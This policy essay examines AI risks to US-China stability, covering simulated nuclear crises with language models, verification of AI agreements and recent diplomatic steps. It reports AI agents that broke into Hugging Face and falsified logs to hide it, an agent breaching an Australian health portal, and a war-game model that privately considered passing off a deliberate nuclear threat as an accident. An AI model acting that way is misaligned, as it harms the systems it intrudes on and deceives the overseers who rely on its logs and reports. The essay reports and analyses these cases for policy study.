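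The least convincing step in this chain is the commander's approval of the strike. Lawyers, other agencies and the head of government are most likely to review advice closely when it recommends attacking another nuclear power. A model could do harm less visibly by leaving out options. If it drafts three options and none of them is to wait, the commander chooses freely from a bad list, and the headquarters still follows every rule about human control.

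### Each side misreads the other's systems

Two states can alarm each other even if their software works perfectly. Suppose each has a program that estimates the chance that unusual activity is preparation for an attack. State A fears surprise most and puts its forces on alert at 10%. State B worries more about false alarms and waits for 60%. If both programs estimate 20%, A goes on alert. B would do that only on strong evidence, so it concludes that A either has information B lacks or is planning an attack. B alerts its own forces, A's program detects the change, and A prepares to fire.

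Different priorities add a separate danger in this case, because two states that distrusted each other just as much but used the same threshold would have been more likely to understand each other's alert. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, Gupta (2020) relays a suggestion from a CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania that governments compare how they weigh false alarms against missed threats. Gupta adds that such cooperation could reduce miscalculation but could also help both sides build more effective military AI.

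This chain would most probably break between alert and shooting. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days, but nobody fired, and diplomats settled the dispute with a carefully worded letter. The two governments disagreed about which pilot was to blame, but neither thought the other had ordered a collision. But a crash between autonomous aircraft would leave no crew to question, and the best evidence would be software that neither military wanted to show the other.

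### A stray AI agent looks like a state attack

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

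OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the four days between, governments could read about the attack, but even OpenAI could not have told them who was behind it. In the Australian case, VOA does not say how Canberra found out. How a government finds out matters because an intrusion looks like spying when the victim has to discover it alone, whereas a prompt warning from the company makes it look like an accident.

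Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect Washington. Suppose the portal had instead belonged to China's health ministry. Chinese investigators would find that a skilled intruder had come from American servers and, if it behaved like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had falsified the logs. Washington would truthfully explain that a company's agent had strayed from its task during a test, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated the Hugging Face attack and thought its main purpose was to understand how the agents' own test was scored, but a foreign intelligence service might find that hard to believe.

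The reverse case, in which a DeepSeek agent was found in an American hospital's computers, would be no easier, because American security agencies have already accused DeepSeek of copying models, probably with Beijing's knowledge.

An intrusion by a stray agent could therefore lead to conflict if the target concludes that a government ordered it and retaliates. Retaliation by force is the least likely step. After Russian intelligence entered several American government agencies in 2020 through software from the company SolarWinds, Washington imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. In their scenarios, Jensen and colleagues class cyber operations below the use of force, in line with research on how states treat them. Retaliation by force would be more likely if an agent disabled something important during an existing crisis, especially anything connected to nuclear weapons. Cai notes that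 technologically advanced states expect larger losses from cyber conflict because they depend more on networks. This gives them good reason to be alarmed by an intrusion, but also to avoid escalating it.

Experts disagree about when one government should warn the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would likely trigger the planned US-China incident channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would meet Triolo's standard but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Such rules would still miss accidents that the companies had not noticed.

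### What models do in simulated crises

If officers come to rely on AI advice, its content matters. Researchers have studied it by asking language models to lead or advise states in war games and written scenarios. The two most recent large experiments are reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Like the team's 2025 benchmark, the second comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI.

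| Experiment | Models | Set-up | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2, Llama 2 | Eight invented nations, all run by the same model, over 14 simulated days | 10 runs per model in each of 3 scenarios |
| Lamparth and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | American officials in a crisis with China near Taiwan | 80 games per configuration, compared with the human teams |
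| Jensen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral, Qwen2, two Llama 3.1 models | Single questions about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with real countries | 400 scenarios, 66,473 questions |
| Payne, 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Two invented nuclear powers that choose their moves at the same time | 21 games, 329 turns |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Qwen3 | Single questions about nuclear policy, with real countries | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers |

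In an early game run by Rivera and colleagues, models could choose from 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear strikes. None of them significantly reduced tensions over the two weeks, and all built up their forces although they could have disarmed. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, and one reason it gave was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 used them in up to 0.2% of its actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them.

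Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in a wargame. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the second half of the game, the AI weapon misfired and killed members of the Chinese maritime militia. Among teams that had been cautious until then, 65% of the human teams responded aggressively, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models. Telling the models that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. A planner who asked one of these models how a particular Chinese leader would react might therefore have received a generic leader's reaction.

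Payne's newer models did form distinct and often accurate pictures of their opponents. They also used nuclear weapons far more. Claude used at least tactical ones in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because a rule meant to imitate accidents raised its already extreme moves by another step. When one player threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one.

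The accident rule is a small test of the fear that rivals will misread each other. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and only the player whose move the rule had changed knew that it was unintended. Some models considered taking advantage of this. In its private notes, Claude reasoned that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. If stray AI agents become common, governments may also be tempted to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

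Time pressure also mattered, at least for GPT-5.2, which used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the increase.

On the nuclear benchmark, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, although the rate for nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22%. These results look calmer than Payne's partly because Payne's count games instead of answers. A 2% chance of recommending nuclear use on each turn would give about a 27% chance of doing so at least once in sixteen turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. The rest of the difference may come from pressure building over many turns, which a single question cannot reproduce. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) put six models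 through four real-world crisis scenarios. The models chose much as people did at first and then diverged, and they mostly justified their choices with stability, coordination and lower risk.

### Does it matter which model, or which country?

Models differ in how readily they recommend escalation. In 2025 Jensen and colleagues found that Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Llama model recommended it significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In the 2026 benchmark, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how aggressive its recommendations are. It can also be hard to classify a single model as cautious or aggressive. Gemini was the model that most often recommended no escalation, but also the one that most often recommended nuclear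 use.

The answers also varied with the country named in the question, though not in a consistent direction. The 2025 models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In the 2026 experiment, which put different countries into otherwise identical nuclear crises, the average share of nuclear threats or use ranged from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. China's share was just below Britain's. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of the differences may be appropriate given states' different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

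The same benchmark included questions on whether states should cooperate on arms control. GLM and Gemini answered against cooperation about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 favored it in more than half of their answers. The answers against cooperation may not show firm opposition, because when some of the questions were repeated with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions.

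### How much do the experiments prove?

These experiments prove little about how a war would start. A model has nothing at stake when it loses a simulated city, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) states that its primary aim is not to claim that models mirror human leaders or states. The experiments also test models as their developers sell them, whereas a military would add its own data, instructions and checks. There is no public evidence that any government lets a language model make decisions like those in the experiments.

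The models' answers are also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points when the question included sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, while most models changed less. This instability makes it risky to draw conclusions from Payne's 21 games, or from any single run. It is also a practical objection to using such models as advisers, since a general who asks the same question twice may get very different advice.

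### Could AI calm a crisis?

AI could also reduce some of these dangers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can take in more information than people, process it faster and suggest ideas without human emotion. A program that compared Petrov's satellite warning with radar and other intelligence might have exposed the false alarm within seconds. This would then have given officers more time to think, unless their commanders used the time saved to act sooner.

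Lamparth and colleagues also see a use for models before a crisis. War games with people are slow and expensive, and cheap simulations could let governments test many more ways to avoid inadvertent escalation. Models sometimes give the right warning. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and de-escalated. In another, it identified a dangerous spiral but still launched a large nuclear attack.

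*Managing Escalation* also points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down and put themselves in their opponent's position, so they do not always need more data or speed. Better information can also make a crisis worse, because images showing that a rival's missile launchers are still in their garages also show where to strike them.

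## Can states that distrust each other make an AI agreement that holds?

In 1961 the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. On this definition, mistrust is the reason for an agreement rather than an obstacle to one, since states that trust each other seldom need inspectors. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but four years later he signed a treaty with it that abolished a class of missiles and let each side post inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

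States that distrust each other can make an AI agreement that holds if they would probably detect cheating in time and a cheater would expect to lose by it. In a trust dilemma, inspection can then give a government enough confidence to show restraint, even if its opinion of its rival has not improved.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the agreement. The missile treaty offers some support for the second claim, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. But the two sides had long since destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty.

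### What an inspection gives away

Arms control is rare even though arming is expensive for everyone. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this mainly to inspection, which must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state's security.

Inspections that check whether a country is keeping an AI agreement can also expose its secrets. Suppose China promises not to train models above a certain size and lets American inspectors into a large data centre in Guizhou. If they only count the chips, they learn how much computing the site could do but not what it has done. To find that out, they would need the power records, the network layout, the code and perhaps the model itself, which would also show them how well Huawei's chips work and how Chinese engineers train their models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could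 Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors could learn details of the hardware and its vulnerabilities that would help anyone planning sabotage. OpenAI would have the same worries about Chinese inspectors in Texas, and would also fear for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a copy would erase much of the American lead.

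An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to catch a violation without seriously harming the inspected state. For missiles that level was fairly easy to find, because a satellite can count silos without showing how a guidance system works. For data centres it may not exist yet, since inspectors need to know what the chips computed, which is very close to what the owner wants to hide. The same data centre may also serve both military and civilian purposes, which complicates an agreement further. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

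One solution is to restrict what inspectors' instruments can record. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the host could examine the aircraft before take-off. The equivalent for AI would be a sealed computer that reads the secret records and reports only whether they comply with the rules, though both governments would have to trust the computer.

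Another option is a cruder rule. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that, if all else fails, states could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors would learn very little else from a chip that is off, but its owner would also earn nothing from it. In general, the more a rule allows states to keep doing with their chips, the more the inspectors have to see.

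### What could inspectors check?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must confirm both that the computing a state declares follows the rules and that the state is not hiding other computing. The proposals cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so they would not affect ordinary users or small companies.

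An audit of a declared training run could go like this:

1. The developer hands over the code, the training data and copies of the model saved along the way, all in sealed form.
2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random and repeat them on a small cluster of chips that both governments have secured. If the developer has been honest, each stretch should lead from one saved copy to the next.
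3. Power meters and other sensors estimate how much computing the whole data centre did. Inspectors check whether the declared jobs add up to that total.
4. The secured cluster runs agreed tests on the finished model, for example to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

The third step is to account for how the chips were used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. The owner declares 600,000 for training and 250,000 for serving customers, leaving 50,000 unexplained. Those could be idle time or a secret project that used about 550 chips for the whole period.

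Safeguards inside the chips could make such audits more precise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor on each device that could certify what the chip has done or block forbidden uses. But the processor could contain a back door. People have long suspected America's National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, so Beijing would be unlikely to rely on an American security chip.

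Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways for distrustful states to share a device. They could design it together and make each other justify every choice. They could also put two security processors in each device, one from each side, and have the device lock itself if the two disagree. Or each side could build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, since it would have every reason to make the casing strong.

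Inspectors would need to monitor factories too. If they take apart one in every thousand devices from the production line, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 doctored devices. The chance is over 99% if there are 5,000 doctored devices, but under 10% if there are 100. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating but poorly against the theft of a single model, for which one doctored device might be enough.

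The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could show | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now | Insiders may be loyal or good at lying |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether a cluster ran only the declared job | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
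| Power meters and repeated training | Whether declared jobs account for the computing done | Needs development | Developers could write code to fool the check |
| Safeguards inside chips | A detailed record of each chip's work | Some features are common, but not secure enough against a hostile state | States may distrust the maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |

Baker and colleagues expect that each of these methods could eventually give meaningful evidence on its own, but they warn that states could probably evade the technical ones until engineers have made much more progress. An agreement signed now would therefore depend mostly on people willing to disclose what they know. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays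 informants 10–30% of the fines it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. But exposing a secret state project is more dangerous than reporting financial fraud. Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in prison for revealing Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, and a Chinese engineer could expect punishment at least as harsh.

### What would stay hidden?

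Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest thing for inspectors to find. Intelligence agencies can look for big ones by tracking heavy electricity use and purchases of chips that only a handful of factories can make. But small ones can also produce useful research. Scher cites a study of the technical improvements behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

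Better methods reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs. Barnett quotes estimates that the computing power required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a forbidden model would take 100,000 chips today. At the slow rate, about 3,700 chips could do the same job in the same time after three years, and at the fast rate, 28 would be enough after two. Inspectors who began by watching a few dozen giant sites would eventually have to search places as small as office basements.

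For that reason Scher wants an agreement to restrict some research as well as large training runs, and lists 28 ways of checking compliance. One clever method detects small hidden laboratories indirectly. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a state that made a discovery in secret would want to test it on a large cluster. If inspectors review the code that runs on the large declared clusters, an unfamiliar training method would reveal the secret laboratory. The check fails if the state also has a large secret cluster.

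For now, the small number of experts makes secret projects easier to detect. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview the most important ones regularly. But once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips. Scher also acknowledges that a government could abuse its powers to monitor researchers, using them for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

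A state cannot prove that it has deleted a model either, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and a copy would fit on a cheap disk. Barnett concludes that governments that may one day want restraint should prevent the most dangerous models from being trained. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so they are more inclined than most to think a halt is worth this trouble. That makes their lists of what inspectors would miss more credible.

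### How long could a pause last?

Inspection also has to remain good enough for as long as the agreement runs. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that this gets harder with time. The paper models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their models but continue their safety research. They also keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months.

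If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. It would need more than six months because 81% of its progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. A follower that waited a year before cheating would have more chips and need only 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' models would look unchanged, but the leader would then have less than half as long to notice the cheating and respond.

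Whether the pause survives depends on what each country gets from it. In Gan's main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2, while the one left waiting receives 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes work and both get 1.0.

Let *P* be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating is then worth 1.0 × *P* + 3.2 × (1 − *P*), which falls below 2.5 when *P* is above 32%. In the model, inspectors detect cheating *m* times a month on average, so their chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, they need a monthly rate of 0.383/*w*, which doubles if the time available halves.

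Inspection costs each country 27 × *m*. Neither will pay more than 1.5, because that is all it gains by pausing instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than bear the cost. For comparison, Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year American-Chinese pause.

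Some changes to the terms let the pause hold much longer. If the follower also has to match the leader's safety research, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and it can hold until month 25.5. If inspection costs half as much, it can hold until month 31.8. The example stops there because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheat could catch up. If inspection costs twice as much, the pause cannot hold even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9, eight months less than it otherwise would.

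Closely matched rivals have less time to make a pause work. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for the pause to work at the original cost. So even if China becomes more willing to negotiate as it catches up, as some hope, there would be less time for a pause.

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The 32% chance of detection is probably the most generous part of the example, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A government that would accept no more than a 10% chance of successful cheating would need six times as much inspection at the start. That would cost about 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing instead of racing.

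The model also leaves out Coe and Vaynman's obstacle. Gan counts the resources that inspection uses but not the harm done by what the inspectors learn. If that harm is as large as the loss of resources, the total loss from inspection doubles, and at that level there is no agreement. Better ways of keeping secrets during an inspection may therefore matter as much as reducing the resources it uses.

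The threat to resume must also be believable. Gan tests the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a full race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At those odds, the leader would rather stay paused and fall behind than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection will deter it from cheating. The threat works only after about six months of safety research has made a race survivable enough, and the pause can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The reluctance to punish violations that the National Institute for Public Policy complains about may therefore be rational, though violators can still exploit it.

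Other assumptions make the pause look more fragile than it might be. Gan assumes a country has lost once its rival passes the frozen frontier. But in the main example, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for an attack. The pause also has a time limit only because both countries keep adding chips. An agreement that froze their stocks would remove that limit, although companies with customers waiting would oppose it.

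In this model, enough inspection turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each government does best to comply if the other complies and to race if the other races. Inspection therefore gives each government a reason to expect the other to comply, but the agreement still depends on that trust.

### Could one side reassure the other alone?

Some steps do not require a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The aim is to remove a motive for preventive war. This is the commitment problem again, and Patell and Guest acknowledge how hard it is to solve.

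Spending money to show goodwill does not work. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a state that means no harm and 100 to one that plans to dominate its rivals later. The harmless state will pay up to 20 to reassure its rivals, but the dangerous one will pay the same, so rivals cannot tell from the payment which kind of state they face.

A promise is more convincing if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. A president who publicly swore to respect China's sovereignty would lose some credibility by going back on it. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to Beijing, and a country with overwhelming power might not care what foreigners thought. Patell and Guest also point out that intentions change, because new people take office and power changes the people who have it.

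They consider a stronger pledge, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The pledge would have to be enormous to matter to a country that AI had made far richer, and that country might take the chips back. They think it very unlikely that Washington would agree to anything like this today.

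More modest measures include consulting Congress before any first strike, reducing the secrecy around weapons designed with AI, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave. Even these could backfire. For example, a new rule about AI-designed weapons might lead Beijing to think such weapons were nearly ready.

This could reassure Beijing only because it is not certain that AI will bring overwhelming power, that the United States will get it first or that Washington would use it against China. In the earlier example of preventive war, China attacked if it saw a one-in-two chance of a steep decline but kept the peace if it saw a one-in-four chance. Signals too weak to prove good intentions could still lower Beijing's estimate by that much. Beijing would find it harder to send such signals itself, because no court or opposition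 party can hold the Communist Party to its word.

### What safety work could rivals share?

Joint research is another modest step, and scientists are already taking it. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, according to the figures in Bucknall and colleagues. They list four risks for a government that cooperates with a rival on AI safety:

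- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the government itself.
- It could expose secrets. A joint study of how AI might attack power grids, for example, would require each side to describe its own grid.
- The rival could misuse its access, perhaps by planting a back door in shared software.

On these grounds, they judge two kinds of work the easiest to share. One is research on verification, because a method for proving how much computing a training run used will not make the next model more capable. The other is writing common procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident and rules on whom to tell, because these mostly put into words what both sides already know. They are more cautious about shared computing facilities, which people can use for other purposes, and about joint testing of models, because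 tests for weapons skills involve secret weapons knowledge.

A government that helps build a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so their ranking shows which kinds are least risky, not which are most useful. Verification research seems to be both, because an agreement would lack the instruments in the table above.

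A good precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Neither government had to accept a new limit first. The measurements helped them agree on how to verify an earlier treaty limiting the size of tests, which both ratified two years later. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment with a small computing cluster in a neutral country and a model that nobody minds losing. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run and the other would try to find it.

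### Do the states need to share values?

Inspections and power metering do not require the two governments to share a philosophy, but both governments must prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If either thinks that AI is safe and that winning matters above all else, the sceptics are right that it will not give up what it considers critical.

States also have to agree on what the rule forbids, and differing values can make this harder for some rules than for others. A ban on models that endanger "social stability" would mean different things in Beijing and Washington, while a limit on the number of chips in a training run would mean the same in both. But the chip limit may miss the real danger. Baker and colleagues stress that verifying a technical rule is a separate problem from knowing whether the rule makes anyone safer.

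Values also matter to an agreement, because states with similar aims need less inspection and can keep it for longer. Gan's example gives each country a payoff of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for being in control afterwards. The second number should be higher for governments that dread living under each other's values. If it is 6 instead of 4, Gan's formulas imply that the pause can hold only until about month 12. If it is 2, a country gains nothing by cheating even if it is never caught, so inspectors have nothing to deter. This pattern holds between 2 and 6, but the effect does not grow indefinitely, because a larger prize also gives both countries more to lose in a catastrophe.

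Enemies have sometimes reached agreements without coming to like each other. Jane Vaynman, who co-wrote the paper on why arms control is rare, argues in a 2026 book that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make a deal possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. If she is right, the opportunity for an AI agreement may come at short notice, and governments will have to use whatever inspection methods engineers have finished by then.

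## What have governments agreed so far, and has it reduced the risk?

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also announced an understanding on military AI, but neither government has put it in writing, and none of these agreements is legally binding.

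| Step | What the two sides defined | Who must act | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | The principle of human control, without details | Each president | Nothing |
| Promise of talks, May 2026 | That the governments would talk | Unnamed officials | Whether they talked (they did, in September) |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Its subject and the month of the next exchange | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Whether meetings take place |
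| Incident channel, September 2026 | That it should exist | Nobody named in public | Whether it opens |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Two different versions, both from Bessent | Unclear | Nothing |

### From Lima to Beijing

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment, so neither can easily deny it. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, so the Lima statement added China but not Russia.

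Neither side explained what "human control" means. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a strike in response, the statement would allow it, because a human made the decision. Nobody can check compliance, because nuclear powers do not let rivals inspect their command systems. The pledge probably changed little, since there was no public sign that either government planned to leave the launch decision to a machine. Still, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* later described the pledge as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached.

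A Chinese press release from August 2024, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), indicated that there would be a second round of the Geneva talks, but that round never took place. According to Asia Society, the dialogue ended with the change of American administration, mainly because of who had staffed it.

Official contacts resumed in earnest after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could break into computers. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May (South China Morning Post, 2026). Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. By late July the governments had still not settled the participants, venue or agenda,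 according to Quartz. The first session took place in September, about eighteen weeks after the summit.

Rivals should find it easy to share Bessent's aim of keeping strong models from criminals, because it targets third parties. But most Chinese developers release their models openly, so a serious effort would burden China more than the United States.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the September agreement, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The matching texts are an improvement on the separate and rather hostile accounts that the two governments issued after Geneva, although an exchange of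 views does not commit either government to anything.

China's Ministry of Commerce said the dialogue is part of the existing trade consultations under He Lifeng and Bessent and held its first session during their talks of 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives it two senior sponsors who already meet often, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs and chips. Researchers at Brookings had advised governments to keep any talks on export controls separate from those on the risks of AI models. The same two officials are also responsible for a trade truce that comes up for renewal on 10 January.

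The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI and presented the dialogue as a step towards global cooperation, Yeni Şafak reported. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Both governments can accept a meeting about risks, but they would probably disagree about any proposal to turn its conclusions into rules.

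### What the incident channel lacks

An incident channel needs a definition of an incident and named people at each end. Each government also needs a way to learn what its companies' systems have done, and both need a procedure to follow in the hours after an alert. Neither government has published any of these.

The American side had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan, but the White House did not define an incident when it announced the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what notice each side would give the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents are either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. These would lead to very different calls, because a caller reporting an accident has something to admit,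 while a caller reporting an attack is making an accusation or asking for help against somebody else.

The governments would also have to decide whether to report near misses such as the breach of the Australian health portal. The breach happened during a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, and OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

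Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Engineers at CAISI could read an intruder's logs and judge whether an agent had strayed from its instructions, but Treasury officials who negotiate tariffs could not. The engineers would also need a direct route to both leaders, since an alert about nuclear command systems should, in Sisson's view, reach them quickly. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also promised at the September summit to work faster on military crisis communications. It is not obvious which line an officer should use if an AI system caused trouble for a warship.

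Neither the United States nor China has a national reporting rule designed for this purpose. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Officials could build on either rule. But California has no authority to conduct foreign policy, and its 15-day deadline could be too slow in an international crisis, since the Cuban missile crisis lasted only 13 days.

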